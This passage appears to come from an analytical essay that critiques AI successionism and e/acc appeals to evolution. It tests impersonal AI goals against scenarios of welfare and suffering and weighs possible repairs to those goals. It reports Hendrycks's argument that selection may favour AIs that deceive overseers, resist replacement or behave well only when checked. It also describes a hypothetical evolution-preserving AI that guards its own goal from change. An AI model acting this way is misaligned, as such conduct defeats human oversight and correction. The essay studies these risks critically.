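| Faggella | A means | Consciousness and expanding potentia |
| Goertzel | One form of growth | Joy, growth and choice together |

None of them proposes an instruction simply to keep evolution going. E/acc comes closest, and it shares an argument with many looser appeals to cosmic evolution.

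### From a trend to a value

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Life, or the universe as a whole, tends towards more capable forms.
2. This tendency is good, or at least has authority over us.
3. AI continues it.
4. Therefore we should not bind AI to human interests.

Biologists dispute the first premise, as the debate over whether selection drives complexity upwards shows. E/acc tries to support it with physics instead, citing a theorem about processes that release heat. If a process produces an amount of entropy σ, in suitable units, then

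*P*(forward) / *P*(reverse) = *e*^σ

The theorem compares a process with its own reversal, so it explains why eggs break and don't reassemble, but it does not compare one possible future with another. Suppose future A produces 10 units of entropy and future B produces 5. A is then about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal, and B is about 150 times as likely as its reversal. But if A's reversal is a million times less likely than B's, B will happen about 6,700 times as often as A. England's own equations include a term for how easily each change can occur. The claim that the universe exponentially favours whatever captures more energy leaves this term out.

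Even if high-entropy futures were always favoured, they would not have to contain intelligence. A forest fire, for example, turns decades of stored energy into heat in an afternoon. Beff Jezos and bayeslord first write about converting free energy into entropy, but later about converting it into "utility". The theorem is about entropy, so the word "utility" adds a value that isn't part of the physics.

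The third premise depends on what "evolution" means. Sutton told Patel that AI marks a transition from replicators, such as plants and people, to an age of design, in which AIs design other AIs and may not reproduce at all. If he is right, AI ends evolution by natural selection rather than continuing it. Design could still be called evolution in a broader sense, since designs also vary and the successful ones spread. But design has a much shorter history, so four billion years of life are weak evidence about where it leads.

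Biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, attacked the second premise in an 1893 lecture at Oxford, *Evolution and Ethics*. He did not doubt that moral feelings had evolved, but he pointed out that immoral ones had too, so the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist. He also warned that "fittest" does not mean "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest survivors might be lichens and microscopic algae. He concluded that society makes moral progress by combating what he called the cosmic process, not by imitating it.

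Ten years later G. E. Moore criticized the philosopher Herbert Spencer for sliding from "more evolved" to "better". Moore argued that if the two terms meant the same thing, nobody could sensibly ask whether a more evolved way of life was better, just as nobody asks whether a bachelor is unmarried. People do ask, so the terms differ in meaning. Moore also noticed that Spencer elsewhere made pleasure the test of good conduct. On that view, evolution is at most a sign of where pleasure will be found, and we should stop following it wherever it leads to less pleasure.

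Moore's argument doesn't rule out discovering that goodness is evolutionary success. "Water" and "H₂O" also differ in meaning, yet chemists discovered that water is H₂O. But a claim to have made such a discovery about goodness has to fit the cases we are surest about, and Huxley's lichens don't fit. Neither does an example from a reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, in which a doctor declines to treat a mother's cancer on the grounds that the will of the universe is for her nutrients to return to the soil. Decay is at least as well established as any trend towards intelligence, and nobody thinks it settles what the doctor should do.

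Appeals to the universe's will face a further difficulty, because people who regulate AI are also part of the universe. If everything that happens expresses the universe's will, so does a successful ban on superintelligence. If only some events express it, someone has to specify which ones.

### If the value lies in what evolution produces

The best reply is that evolution matters because of its results, not because a trend has authority. Evolution turned a planet of microbes into one with music, friendship and science, which no microbe could have planned. Beff Jezos and bayeslord argue that our form of intelligence would never have emerged if every ancestral species had feared evolutionary forks.

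This reply is much stronger, because it appeals to things that most people already value, and we shouldn't assume that we have seen the best of them. But it also changes the goal from continued evolution to the things evolution can produce, such as music and friendship. We should then support evolution when it produces them and interfere when it destroys them, whereas an AI with evolution as its terminal goal would treat the two cases alike.

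The point about ancestors is weaker than it sounds, because only the descendants of successful forks can make it. Most species that ever lived are extinct, and the great majority left no descendants with music or science. The older branch can also survive a fork, as fish did when some of their descendants moved onto land.

### What competition removes

Evolution might also eliminate what it has produced. Bostrom argues this in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), describing two ways a technologically advanced society could lose nearly everything worth having without any war or accident.

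In the first, people upload their minds to computers and start to replace parts of them. If a standard module does arithmetic or negotiates better than the original part, people who install it do better in business, and so do those who replace the next part. Eventually a firm may consist only of efficient modules exchanging data. Bostrom thinks consciousness could depend on having a mind organized roughly like ours, in which case such firms would contain no conscious beings to enjoy the results.

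In the second, the minds stay conscious but work all the time. Humans evolved to enjoy play, art, dancing and conversation, in some cases because these showed off health and skill. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might prove their abilities more efficiently, for instance by letting a trusted auditor inspect them. Lineages that kept devoting resources to humour and art would then grow a little more slowly than those that didn't.

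A small difference is enough. Suppose one lineage grows by 10% per period and a second, which spends some time on leisure, grows by 9%. If they start out equal, then after 1,000 periods the first outnumbers the second by

(1.10 / 1.09)^1000 ≈ 9,250 to 1

With unlimited room, the lineage with leisure would grow vastly larger than when it began, and nobody in it need be worse off. But such growth cannot continue. One tonne of machinery growing at 10% per period would, after 1,000 periods, weigh roughly a hundred times as much as the Milky Way. Once space and energy run short, a lineage's size depends on its share of the population. In a world with room for eight billion beings, the lineage with leisure would decline from four billion members to about 865,000.

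The calculation assumes a constant advantage, but real advantages often change, and in some ecosystems, including Tierra's, rare types benefit from being rare. It also assumes that leisure gives no competitive advantage, though rest and play might make minds more inventive. Beff Jezos and bayeslord go further and say there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligences, because they would lose to conscious ones. They posit that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, but give no evidence. Bostrom's scenario requires only that they might be wrong. Nobody knows whether consciousness helps a machine compete, so relying on competition to produce conscious machines is a gamble.

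Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level of the world order. It could be a democratic world government, a benevolent AI, or a moral code with effective enforcement. It would tax lineages that cared only about growth and support those that kept what makes life worth living. In the example, taking 0.91% of the faster lineage's resources each period would cancel its advantage. The singleton would have to collect this low tax from everyone for as long as the pressure lasts.

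### Selection among AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies similar reasoning to the near future in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later individuals resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions because developers build many kinds, copy or imitate the ones that succeed, and drop the rest.

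Hendrycks then asks which kinds of AI will spread. Companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI may move faster than those that wait for human approval, so competition pushes everyone to hand over more. Suppose that waiting for approval slows a firm's growth from 10% to 9% a year. Cautious firms would immediately start to shrink relative to their faster rivals, and after 76 years their relative size would have fallen by about half. Selection could also favour AIs that deceive their overseers or resist replacement, even if no developer wanted either trait. In nature, cooperation evolved mainly among relatives and among animals that could return favours. Hendrycks expects neither mechanism to protect us, because AIs would be more closely related to one another than to humans, and we might soon have little to offer them in return.

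Hendrycks accepts much of e/acc's forecast but disagrees that the outcome would be good. He thinks competition will favour AIs at our expense, and that this is a reason to restrain competition with safety research, regulation and international cooperation.

People can guide how AIs evolve by choosing which ones to keep. Wolves became dogs because humans kept the friendly ones, and customers will similarly prefer AIs that help them. But customers can select only for what they notice. Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to appear slow in the test meant to eliminate fast ones, and an AI could similarly be helpful only when someone is checking. Customers may also want an AI that helps them at other people's expense.

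Selection might be too weak to matter because it has few variants to choose among. A few companies train the leading models, and each model runs as many nearly identical copies. A company can also change all its copies at once. Selection needs many rounds to build a complicated trait by chance, and a careful developer might notice the trait developing. On the other hand, developers deliberately imitate each other's successes, so useful traits can spread faster than in biology.

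Laws can also change what succeeds. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying is safe, partly because an airline that neglects safety risks losing its licence. Hendrycks recommends this kind of remedy, so his argument, including its title, is best read as a warning about what happens if nobody changes the rules.

### The agent that keeps evolution going

Suppose engineers give a powerful AI the terminal goal of keeping evolution going. It would have to guard against anything that might permanently end competition. One lineage might win and destroy the rest. A group of lineages might agree to stop competing. People might cure every disease, limit how many children anyone has, and settle into a contented society that hardly changes. Each of these outcomes, even the contented society, would lower the AI's score.

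Occasional intervention wouldn't be enough to keep evolution going. If there is a 1% chance each century that some lineage wins permanently, the chance that competition survives for 1,000 centuries is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. An agent that wants evolution to last has to keep that risk close to zero. It therefore needs to watch every lineage, stay stronger than all of them together, and act before any can catch up. It also has to protect its own goal from change, which means exempting itself from the competition and evolution it preserves.

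Variety also needs protection. Beff Jezos and bayeslord cite a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which they take to mean that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variation in fitness among its members. They infer that societies should preserve variation and avoid top-down control. But competition reduces variation. If two lineages start out equally common and grow at 10% and 9% per period, then after 1,000 periods nearly everyone belongs to the faster one, and the variance in growth rates has fallen by a factor of about 2,300. If mutation or invention doesn't supply enough new differences, the controller has to handicap the winners or support the losers.

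The same authors argue that government planners use simple models of complicated systems, receive incomplete information, suppress variety to make their job easier, and fail badly if someone corrupts the top of the hierarchy. These objections apply well to such a controller. A superintelligence might have far better models and information than any ministry, but no one could replace it if it went wrong, so the last objection becomes more serious.

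Change beneath the controller would still be evolution in the biologist's sense, as dog breeding is, because inherited traits would keep changing from one generation to the next. But it wouldn't be evolution in the sense that appeals to e/acc. No lineage could ever become powerful enough to challenge the controller, so every lineage would evolve within limits that the original engineers had set, perhaps without meaning to. One present value, the love of competition, would also be permanent.

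The agent might try to escape the paradox by sharing power among many guardians. If the guardians compete, one may win, and if they work together to prevent that, they are collectively a permanent controller. The agent could instead scatter lineages so widely that the expansion of the universe eventually carried them out of one another's reach, so no winner could take everything. But each isolated region might still end up with its own winner, and the agent would have to leave a controller in every region to prevent it.

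An agent could also decline to intervene and accept that evolution may end some day. It might do this if it valued free competition more than lasting competition, but it would then have little effect on what evolved.

A controlling agent would also have no reason to choose people as what evolves. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, so they go through about 650,000 generations in the 25 years of one human generation, and they need very little material. Digital replicators are faster still. If the score counts generations or new variants, microbes score higher than an equal mass of people.

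Bostrom's singleton would be as powerful as this controller and as hard to remove. He accepts that danger because the singleton would use its power to keep conscious beings and their pleasures from disappearing. The evolutionary controller would protect only evolutionary competition.

### Critics and defenders since 2025

Views like these are now called successionism and have a small but visible following. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article by Sigal Samuel, describes an invitation-only symposium that Faggella held at the New York Academy of Sciences. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

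In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Kulveit (2025) asks why such ideas spread, whether or not they are true. People who build advanced AI mostly know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and they also want to see themselves as good. They may be sad about becoming obsolete, frightened of extinction, and afraid of being on the wrong side of history. A story in which AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves all of this by making the builders heroes and the outcome good. Kulveit thinks that people combine existing ideas in many ways, drawing on ideas such as contempt for human folly, the expanding moral circle and the inevitability of progress, and that the combinations that relieve the tension catch on.

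One commenter replied that the same method works against any belief. For example, the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people enjoy believing in AI risk because it makes them feel they know a secret, but this doesn't show that the risk is unreal. Kulveit answered that successionism needs a special explanation because it makes no predictions and doesn't help people cooperate. He added that ethics and long-range forecasting are so hard that clever people can find deep-sounding reasons for almost any conclusion, and that he knows of hardly any philosophers who endorse the view. His answer assumes that the arguments for successionism are bad. If they are, it helps explain why people accept them, but it gives a reader who finds them good no reason to change their mind.

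Resignation may explain support for AI succession as much as enthusiasm does. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with someone at a large AI company who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no other once superintelligence exists, and he feared extinction more. Sutton's four steps can also make listeners feel resigned, because they present a choice as a forecast. Patel accepted all four steps but pointed out that they leave a wide range of futures open. The steps also fit poorly with Sutton's wish for voluntary change, since people who are free to refuse succession might refuse it.

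Some defenders doubt that it would be violent. At the Toronto conference, according to Rifat, Blaise Agüera y Arcas said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. But there are well-known cases, such as Steller's sea cow, which hunters killed off for meat rather than out of hostility within about 30 years of its discovery by Europeans in 1741.

*Alignment and succession*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, separates two claims that successionists often treat as one. The first is that AIs should steer the future in place of humans. The second is that a universe containing only AIs, with no humans or animals, could be as good as ours or better. Someone might accept either claim without the other, since a benevolent AI could govern a world full of people, or people could govern a world in which most conscious beings were digital.

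The essay compares the second claim to an offer to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener and more fragrant than real ones. The replacement has more of every property on the list but lacks what the visitor loved. Several readers were not persuaded, and one answered that a plastic forest would obviously be worse, then described an improved forest with trees the size of redwoods that grow handholds and fruit, bears that never attack people, and no mosquitoes. The reader is right that improvement is possible, but he judged his forest by what people enjoy about forests, and an AI pursuing evolution would not use that test.

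Another reader felt no closer to humans living 10,000 years from now than to an AI civilization, and expected neither to share present values. This position is consistent, and nothing in biology refutes it, but it supports indifference between the two futures, not a duty to bring about the AI one. Shapiro (2026), who once held the successionist view, likewise grants in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that no law of engineering keeps humans superior to machines. That is a claim about capability, and it doesn't show that humans should make way for machines.

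The essay recommends a kind of territoriality, in which people may defend their place in the world without proving that they deserve it. A commenter objected that AIs could claim the same right over the whole universe, and that the staff of AI companies could use it to justify continuing their work. If everyone pursues their own aims, the strongest will prevail, which is what successionists already expect. The objection is fair. Territoriality can explain why humans may resist replacement, but it needs a further principle that limits everyone's claims, including those of AIs.

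A defender of Faggella in the same discussion thinks that critics have misread him. On this reading, Faggella asks what kind of process should shape the future and favors one that lets life grow more complex while respecting individuals. He doesn't assume that humans must vanish. That would bring him close to Goertzel, but it would also mean that his view rests morally on respect for individuals rather than on evolution. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains from the opposite side that the label excuses too many people, because many in Silicon Valley reject replacement by AI but hope that posthumans, made by transforming people, will supplant our species. The difference matters to people who would agree to be transformed, but the result might be much the same for those who refused.

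Kulveit's direct arguments are better than his account of how the idea spreads. He allows that some future humanity may decide to hand over the world, but argues that people could still become much wiser, individually and together, and should do so before making a choice they can't reverse. Most parents also want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would probably require force or trickery. Someone can favor waiting without thinking that humans are the best possible beings. If a civilization of successors would last a billion years, a delay of 1,000 years would shorten that time by a millionth. Supporters of e/acc can reply that delay is itself dangerous, because a stagnant humanity might destroy itself first, or a less careful country might build the AI. Those are reasons to compare the risks of waiting and not waiting, but they don't support the idea that evolution should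 determine the outcome.

Forethought, a research organization, has published a defence of handing decisions to AI that makes no appeal to evolution. It argues that AIs will come to make much better decisions than we do on many important subjects, and favours AIs that revise their values after careful reflection over ones that preserve something like our present values forever. The case for giving such an AI control would depend on the quality of its judgment, so someone would have to assess that judgment first, and winning a competition would not be enough to show that it was good.

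## Whose welfare these goals protect, and whether they can be repaired

Anyone who wants to assess an AI's judgment needs cases to test it on. Here are five worlds that a powerful AI might be able to bring about, all with the same supply of matter and energy:

- **Flourishing:** a human civilization whose people are mostly healthy, free and happy.
- **Suffering:** a civilization with equally rich cities, libraries and science, whose people live in pain and fear and often die young.
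- **Unconscious:** machines that write, build and discover as much as the people in the flourishing world, but feel nothing.
- **Archive:** a complete record of humanity in a vault, with nobody alive and the rest of the matter unused.
- **Ecosystem:** digital creatures that feel pleasure and pain, and that compete, reproduce and evolve inside a huge computer that the AI built.

The table ranks these worlds under five goals, with 1 as best and equals signs for ties. It assumes that every world except the archive uses the same amount of computation and the AI itself judges what is new or worth learning.

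| Goal | Flourishing | Suffering | Unconscious | Archive | Ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organized complexity (logical depth) | 1= | 1= | 1= | 5 | 1= |
| Learning | 1= | 1= | 1= | 5 | 4 |
| The AI's own empowerment | 3= | 3= | 3= | 1 | 2 |
| Novelty | 2= | 2= | 2= | 5 | 1 |
| Continued evolution | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Total welfare, for comparison | Positive | Negative | Zero | Zero | Unknown |

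The flourishing world does not rank above the suffering one under any of these goals. Under continued evolution it ranks lower, because natural selection is stronger when many die early than when the population is healthy. The unconscious machines rank fourth under that goal because they design their successors instead of reproducing, but they would rank much higher if design counted as evolution.

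The archive ranks last for depth, but at first only by a small margin, because it holds nearly all the depth humanity had when the record was made. It ranks first for the AI's own empowerment because nobody is left to interfere and most of the matter is free to use. The ecosystem ranks second for empowerment because the AI can rewrite any creature in it. It ranks lower for learning because the AI already knows the rules of that world, though what evolves there could still be surprising.

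An agent that optimized hard would choose none of the five, because it could score higher with something else, such as a long, pointless computation or a stream of encrypted zeros.

Even a goal defined in terms of minds can fail to protect welfare. Tegmark suggests that a universe without consciousness has no meaning, on most reasonable definitions of meaning. Maximizing the amount of consciousness would rank the archive and the unconscious machines last, but it could still rank the flourishing and suffering worlds equally.

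### Suffering that leaves the score unchanged

Vidal and Delahaye would probably dispute that the flourishing and suffering worlds tie. They argue that anything that hurts people damages their structural richness, that stress makes them less likely to reproduce, and that happy people build skills and relationships. These claims are often true of the societies we know, but they make suffering bad only when it reduces complexity. A man in chronic pain still forms new memories, and he may write a fine book about the pain. An AI with this goal could let people suffer without losing any complexity, as long as it could keep them productive.

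The ecosystem could contain even more suffering, because natural selection depends on some creatures leaving fewer offspring than others. If each pair of creatures has 1,000 offspring and the population stays the same size, an average of 998 will die before they reproduce. If the offspring can feel hunger and fear, a typical life might contain little else. Many fish produce far more young than can survive, though nobody knows how much the young feel. An AI whose only goal was continued evolution would have no reason to make these deaths painless. Selection might even favour pain, since pain helps creatures avoid injury.

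### Replaceable individuals

Vidal and Delahaye recommend deleting data that are easy to reconstruct. For example, computers can now generate primes so quickly that storing the large tables mathematicians published in the nineteenth century wastes space. By the same rule, an AI could delete a digital person if it had kept the program and the starting data. Vidal and Delahaye also say that murder is wrong because it destroys organized complexity. On that account, a killer who first made a perfect scan of the victim would have destroyed very little organized complexity.

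Utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much welfare as possible, faces a similar problem. In *Taking Life*, published online by the National Humanities Center, Peter Singer writes that one version of utilitarianism treats sentient beings like receptacles of something valuable. It doesn't matter if one breaks, as long as its contents can be moved to another without spilling. He warns readers not to take the metaphor too seriously, because pleasure can't exist apart from a conscious being. The metaphor fits an AI that maximizes complexity much better, because complexity can exist without conscious beings.

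*Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?* (McMahan, 2025) examines Singer's attempt to show that counting what people want would help protect them from being replaced. Singer argued that one happy animal can replace another if neither has any idea of its own future, but that nobody can replace a person who wants to go on living. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart asked why the desires of new people couldn't outweigh that wish. Singer answered that creating a desire is like taking on a debt, and satisfying the desire only pays off the debt. For example, we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water.

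McMahan objects that if Singer were right, satisfying desires could never make a life better than neutral. To explain why people may have children, Singer also has to count the happiness in the children's lives. But if that happiness can outweigh the children's frustrated desires, enough happiness in new people can also outweigh an existing person's wish to live. Singer could give existing desires absolute priority over happiness, but then it would always be wrong to have children.

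In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell defends a form of utilitarianism that values each person separately. He imagines Connie, who has enough antivenom to save one of two poisoned people and is as indifferent about which to save as she would be between a $20 bill and two tens. A better utilitarian would feel torn, because each person matters in their own right. Chappell also suggests that death does a person additional harm by thwarting their plans.

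Only the additional harm, not feeling torn, can change which option has the higher total. Suppose a man's remaining life is worth 40 units of happiness and a substitute's would be worth 42. A penalty of 10 for thwarting his plans would make replacing him the worse option, but replacing him would still be better if the substitute's life were worth 51. To adopt either of Chappell's ideas, an AI that maximized complexity would have to start valuing people for their own sake.

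### Whether favouring humans is a bias

None of the five goals gives people now alive a special claim to the future. Supporters can argue that such a claim would be unfair. Vidal and Delahaye describe moral progress as a circle of concern that widens from the self to family, nation, humanity, other living things and finally complexity in general. On this view, favouring humans is like favouring one's own nation. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a critic who accuses him of binding the future to the prejudices of "four-limbed Squishy Things".

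The charge has some merit, since a being's species is a poor reason to ignore its pain. But people who stopped favoring their own species would care about every being whose life can go well or badly, which is different from caring about complexity. They would still rank the suffering world far below the flourishing one, even if everyone in both worlds were digital.

Some environmental philosophers extend moral concern beyond sentient beings. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, point out that things can arguably go well or badly even for a plant, which needs light and water. This broader concern still doesn't cover everything complex, since symphonies and blockchains have no needs.

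Yudkowsky replies to his critic that he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could never understand. But people who look forward to such a future usually assume that the beings are conscious, enjoy their lives and don't repeat one experience forever. These assumptions express values that a paperclip maximizer wouldn't share. Yudkowsky also claims that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. This claim is harder to establish, because other species might evolve some of the same values, as he concedes elsewhere.

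Concern for all sentient beings might not protect present people either. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers mass-produced minds whose moral claims could together outweigh those of everyone now alive. An AI that maximized total welfare might give such minds our resources. Someone who thinks this would be wrong can appeal to people's rights or to their existing plans and relationships, but has to add these considerations to the goal.

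### What creators would owe digital organisms

An AI whose final goal was continued evolution might create sentient beings itself. Thiel, Bergmann and Grey complained in *A case for investigating the ethics of artificial life* (2003) that there had been little discussion of the moral status of "digital biota". *Artificial Persons* (2026) observes that the public debate about AI has since concentrated on whether AI systems can be sentient, but argues that there is a more direct route to moral status.

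Witkowski and Schwitzgebel doubt that moral status depends much on having a body like ours, since many materials might support a mind. They also discuss David Chalmers's thought experiment about a being like Spock, who perceives and reasons consciously but feels neither pleasure nor pain. Arguably he would still deserve some moral consideration, so a digital organism might matter even if it couldn't suffer.

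The 80-instruction programs in Tierra almost certainly feel nothing, but a much larger simulated world could produce creatures whose capacity to feel is uncertain. If those creatures did deserve moral consideration, their creators would probably owe them more than a stranger would, as Schwitzgebel and Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). Witkowski and Schwitzgebel compare the creator to a parent or pet owner, who makes another being vulnerable and dependent without its consent.

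At a minimum, the creators should therefore look for signs of suffering, reduce it where they can, and plan how the experiment will end. Saving the creatures and pausing their world might be better than deleting them, since someone could restart it later. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) asks whether destroying an AI system that matters morally is comparable to killing an animal, and how to count the systems that might suffer. Both questions are hard to answer for programs that copy themselves and run one another's code.

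Witkowski and Schwitzgebel recommend not creating AIs if it would be unclear whether they deserve the same moral consideration as humans. This rule is harder to follow when systems evolve than when an engineer designs each one, because a lineage that grows more sophisticated in small steps may pass through a stage where its moral status is unclear. Limiting how complex the systems can become would help, but it would violate one of Soros and Stanley's proposed conditions for open-ended evolution.

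*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger goes further and calls for a moratorium until at least 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. He worries about an uncontrolled "suffering explosion" in beings whose experiences we can't reliably assess, a danger that *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) discusses. A moratorium would also delay the creation of happy digital beings, but nobody would suffer from not yet existing.

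Political rights would raise further difficulties. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that giving each copy of an AI one vote would give most of the power to whichever AIs copied themselves fastest. Selection in an evolving population favours the ability to copy quickly. The paper also asks whether we should restrict which digital minds anyone may create. People would have to settle that before starting a digital ecosystem.

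### Repairing the goal

Designers could keep an impersonal goal and add something to protect people. We can find out which of the two protects people by removing each in turn and asking what the AI would do with only the other.

Suppose the designers add welfare to complexity, and each unit of resources produces either 10 points of complexity or 1 point of welfare. The AI will then produce only complexity unless they multiply welfare by more than 10, in which case it will produce only welfare. The AI will produce some of each if both have diminishing returns. For example, the score might be

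√*c* + *w*√*h*

where *c* and *h* are the shares of resources that go to complexity and welfare, and *w* is the weight on welfare. The best share for welfare is then *w*²/(1 + *w*²). A weight of 1 gives welfare half the resources, but a weight of 0.1 gives it only about 1%. Nothing in the definition of complexity helps to choose the weight.

The designers also have to define welfare, which an impersonal goal was supposed to make unnecessary. Arbital describes programmers trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a simulated world. When the programmers say that relationships should be real, it asks what makes a relationship good. If they could finish explaining this, they could remove complexity from the goal, and people would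 be safer because no other aim would compete with their welfare for resources. But if the AI maximized total welfare, individuals would still be replaceable.

A ban on harming sentient beings is less simple than it looks, because almost every large project carries some risk. An AI that could take no risks would hardly be able to act. If it accepted a one-in-a-billion chance of harming someone with each action and took a trillion actions, it would harm about 1,000 beings. The designers would also have to choose between a ban on causing harm, which would let the AI watch people starve, and a ban on allowing harm, which might make it supervise everyone.

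The ban on harm has another gap if "harm" means making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. McMahan describes two cases from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In one, someone could correct a genetic defect in a fetus without any sacrifice but doesn't bother. In the other, someone could have a healthier child instead of a different child whose life will be short and poor, but doesn't bother. The child born in the second case isn't worse off, since that child would otherwise never have existed, yet Parfit considers the two choices equally wrong. Under this definition, the ban would let an AI fill a computer with creatures whose lives were short and poor. The ban is the only protection left, and the goal of complexity gives the AI a reason to look for whatever the ban doesn't cover.

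Measuring the goal relative to humanity also fails to fully protect welfare. An archive gets the top score for human-relative depth, and human empowerment measures what people can do rather than how well their lives go. Both goals protect humans only because they are defined in terms of humans, and neither protects sentient digital creatures unless the designers include them.

Optimizing only mildly is the most promising of these repairs for a limited task. The AI could choose at random from the best 1% of the plans that careful people might propose, instead of searching for the highest-scoring plan. Suppose one in a million of the plans people might propose would be disastrous. Even if all the disastrous plans were in the top 1%, the AI would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing one. This works because careful people's proposals are mostly safe to begin with. If the AI chose from every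 physically possible plan, most of which leave no room for humans, mildness would offer little protection.

The AI would give up many of the best plans, and the risk of disaster would add up over many choices. In the worst case, the chance of at least one disaster after 10,000 independent choices would be about 63%. One of the plans might also be to build a less cautious successor.

### Novelty as one value among several

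Designers could also treat novelty or complexity as one of many things worth having. Yudkowsky makes a good case for including novelty in *In Praise of Boredom*, which lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would do the most harm. By boredom he means wanting new things to learn at a middle level of abstraction. People don't need to get tired of breathing, or of changing their beliefs to fit the evidence, but playing the same level of a video game forever would be boring, even if the colours changed slightly each time.

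He argues that humans want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, not just as a means to other ends. The superintelligence, by contrast, explores only until it has found the best cheesecake. Aliens without a desire for novelty might spend eternity playing the most exciting level of the most exciting game they had found.

In *Value is Fragile*, he tests such values by removing one at a time:

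- A mind with every human value except boredom replays a single perfect experience until the end of time.
- A mind that values feelings but not what they are about feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend, without having done either.
- A mind that places no value on experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them.

The first case is good evidence that novelty belongs on the list. The third shows why novelty can't be the only item on it, since that future could contain endless novelty. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such an unconscious discoverer is possible.

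Some readers thought *In Praise of Boredom* described Eliezer Yudkowsky's own tastes. Many people enjoy bowling or *Mario Kart* for years, and one commenter doubted that a musician loses interest in a Bach partita after learning to analyze it completely. Another asked whether people with simpler tastes could have half the resources and make them last longer. These are good reasons for an AI to offer people novelty without forcing it on them.

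Variety may also matter across a whole population. *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill with Christian Tarsney, points out that many theories of welfare recommend spending a fixed supply of resources on copies of a few kinds of being. It proposes an alternative in which each additional near-copy adds less value. Suppose each one adds 1% less than the one before. A thousand copies of a life worth 1 unit would be worth about 100 units in total, while a thousand very different lives worth 0.9 each would be worth about 900. MacAskill stresses in a reply to comments that a second copy is still worth almost as much as the first.

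*The Saturation View* makes the value of variety depend on welfare. On this view, a world of unconscious machines would have no value, however varied the machines were, because it would contain no welfare to spread across different kinds of experience. Variety also has limits. *Replication Ethics* (2017) shows that, under certain mathematical assumptions about possible lives, any large enough population must contain two lives that are nearly the same.

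*The Reified Referent* warns that valuing variety could widen the range of experiences to include worse ones. A designer could avoid this by counting variety only among good experiences, but would then need a way to tell which experiences are good.

### Leaving room for moral change

The defence of openness is different and rests on the fear, discussed earlier, that an AI would make mistaken values permanent. An error that people would have corrected within a century could then last as long as civilization.

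MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, thinks it would be "a great mistake" to commit now to one vision of the ideal future. To illustrate the stakes, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but would achieve only 10% of the value it could if it did. Making survival certain would then add 2% of the best feasible future's value, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72%. He concedes that improving those futures may be harder than preventing catastrophe, so the figures alone don't determine which deserves more effort.

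MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a very good future, even if it doesn't yet know what that future would be. He thinks viatopia would probably involve very little risk of catastrophe, many flourishing moral views, many futures still open, and careful reflection before major decisions. As one practical step, he suggests making some commitments explicitly temporary.

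Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* illustrates the danger of fixing a goal in terms of what we now understand. He imagines humans who faithfully serve ants. In one version, the humans may take only actions that the ants can recognize. When a fungus strikes, they lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In another, the Ant Hill is a sacred concept. Humans fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it, but never move the ants to another planet because that might require a slightly different anthill. In a third, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and can't agree.

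Conitzer finds none of these arrangements completely satisfactory, and he does not argue that openness is valuable in itself. But his examples count against permanently giving an AI an impersonal goal as much as they count against giving it a human one. Logical depth is a concept from twentieth-century computer science, and an AI told to maximize it forever would keep doing so even if people later found a much better account of what matters.

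Leaving room for moral change is different from valuing change itself. A society that abolishes slavery can protect everyone's freedom to criticize its laws and still keep slavery illegal forever. An AI that valued moral change for its own sake would have a reason to bring slavery back, and later to abolish it again. An AI that wanted to keep as many futures open as possible would object to a permanent ban, because the ban rules some futures out. MacAskill wants society to keep its options open so that it can find a very good future, and a society that found one could give up the worse options.
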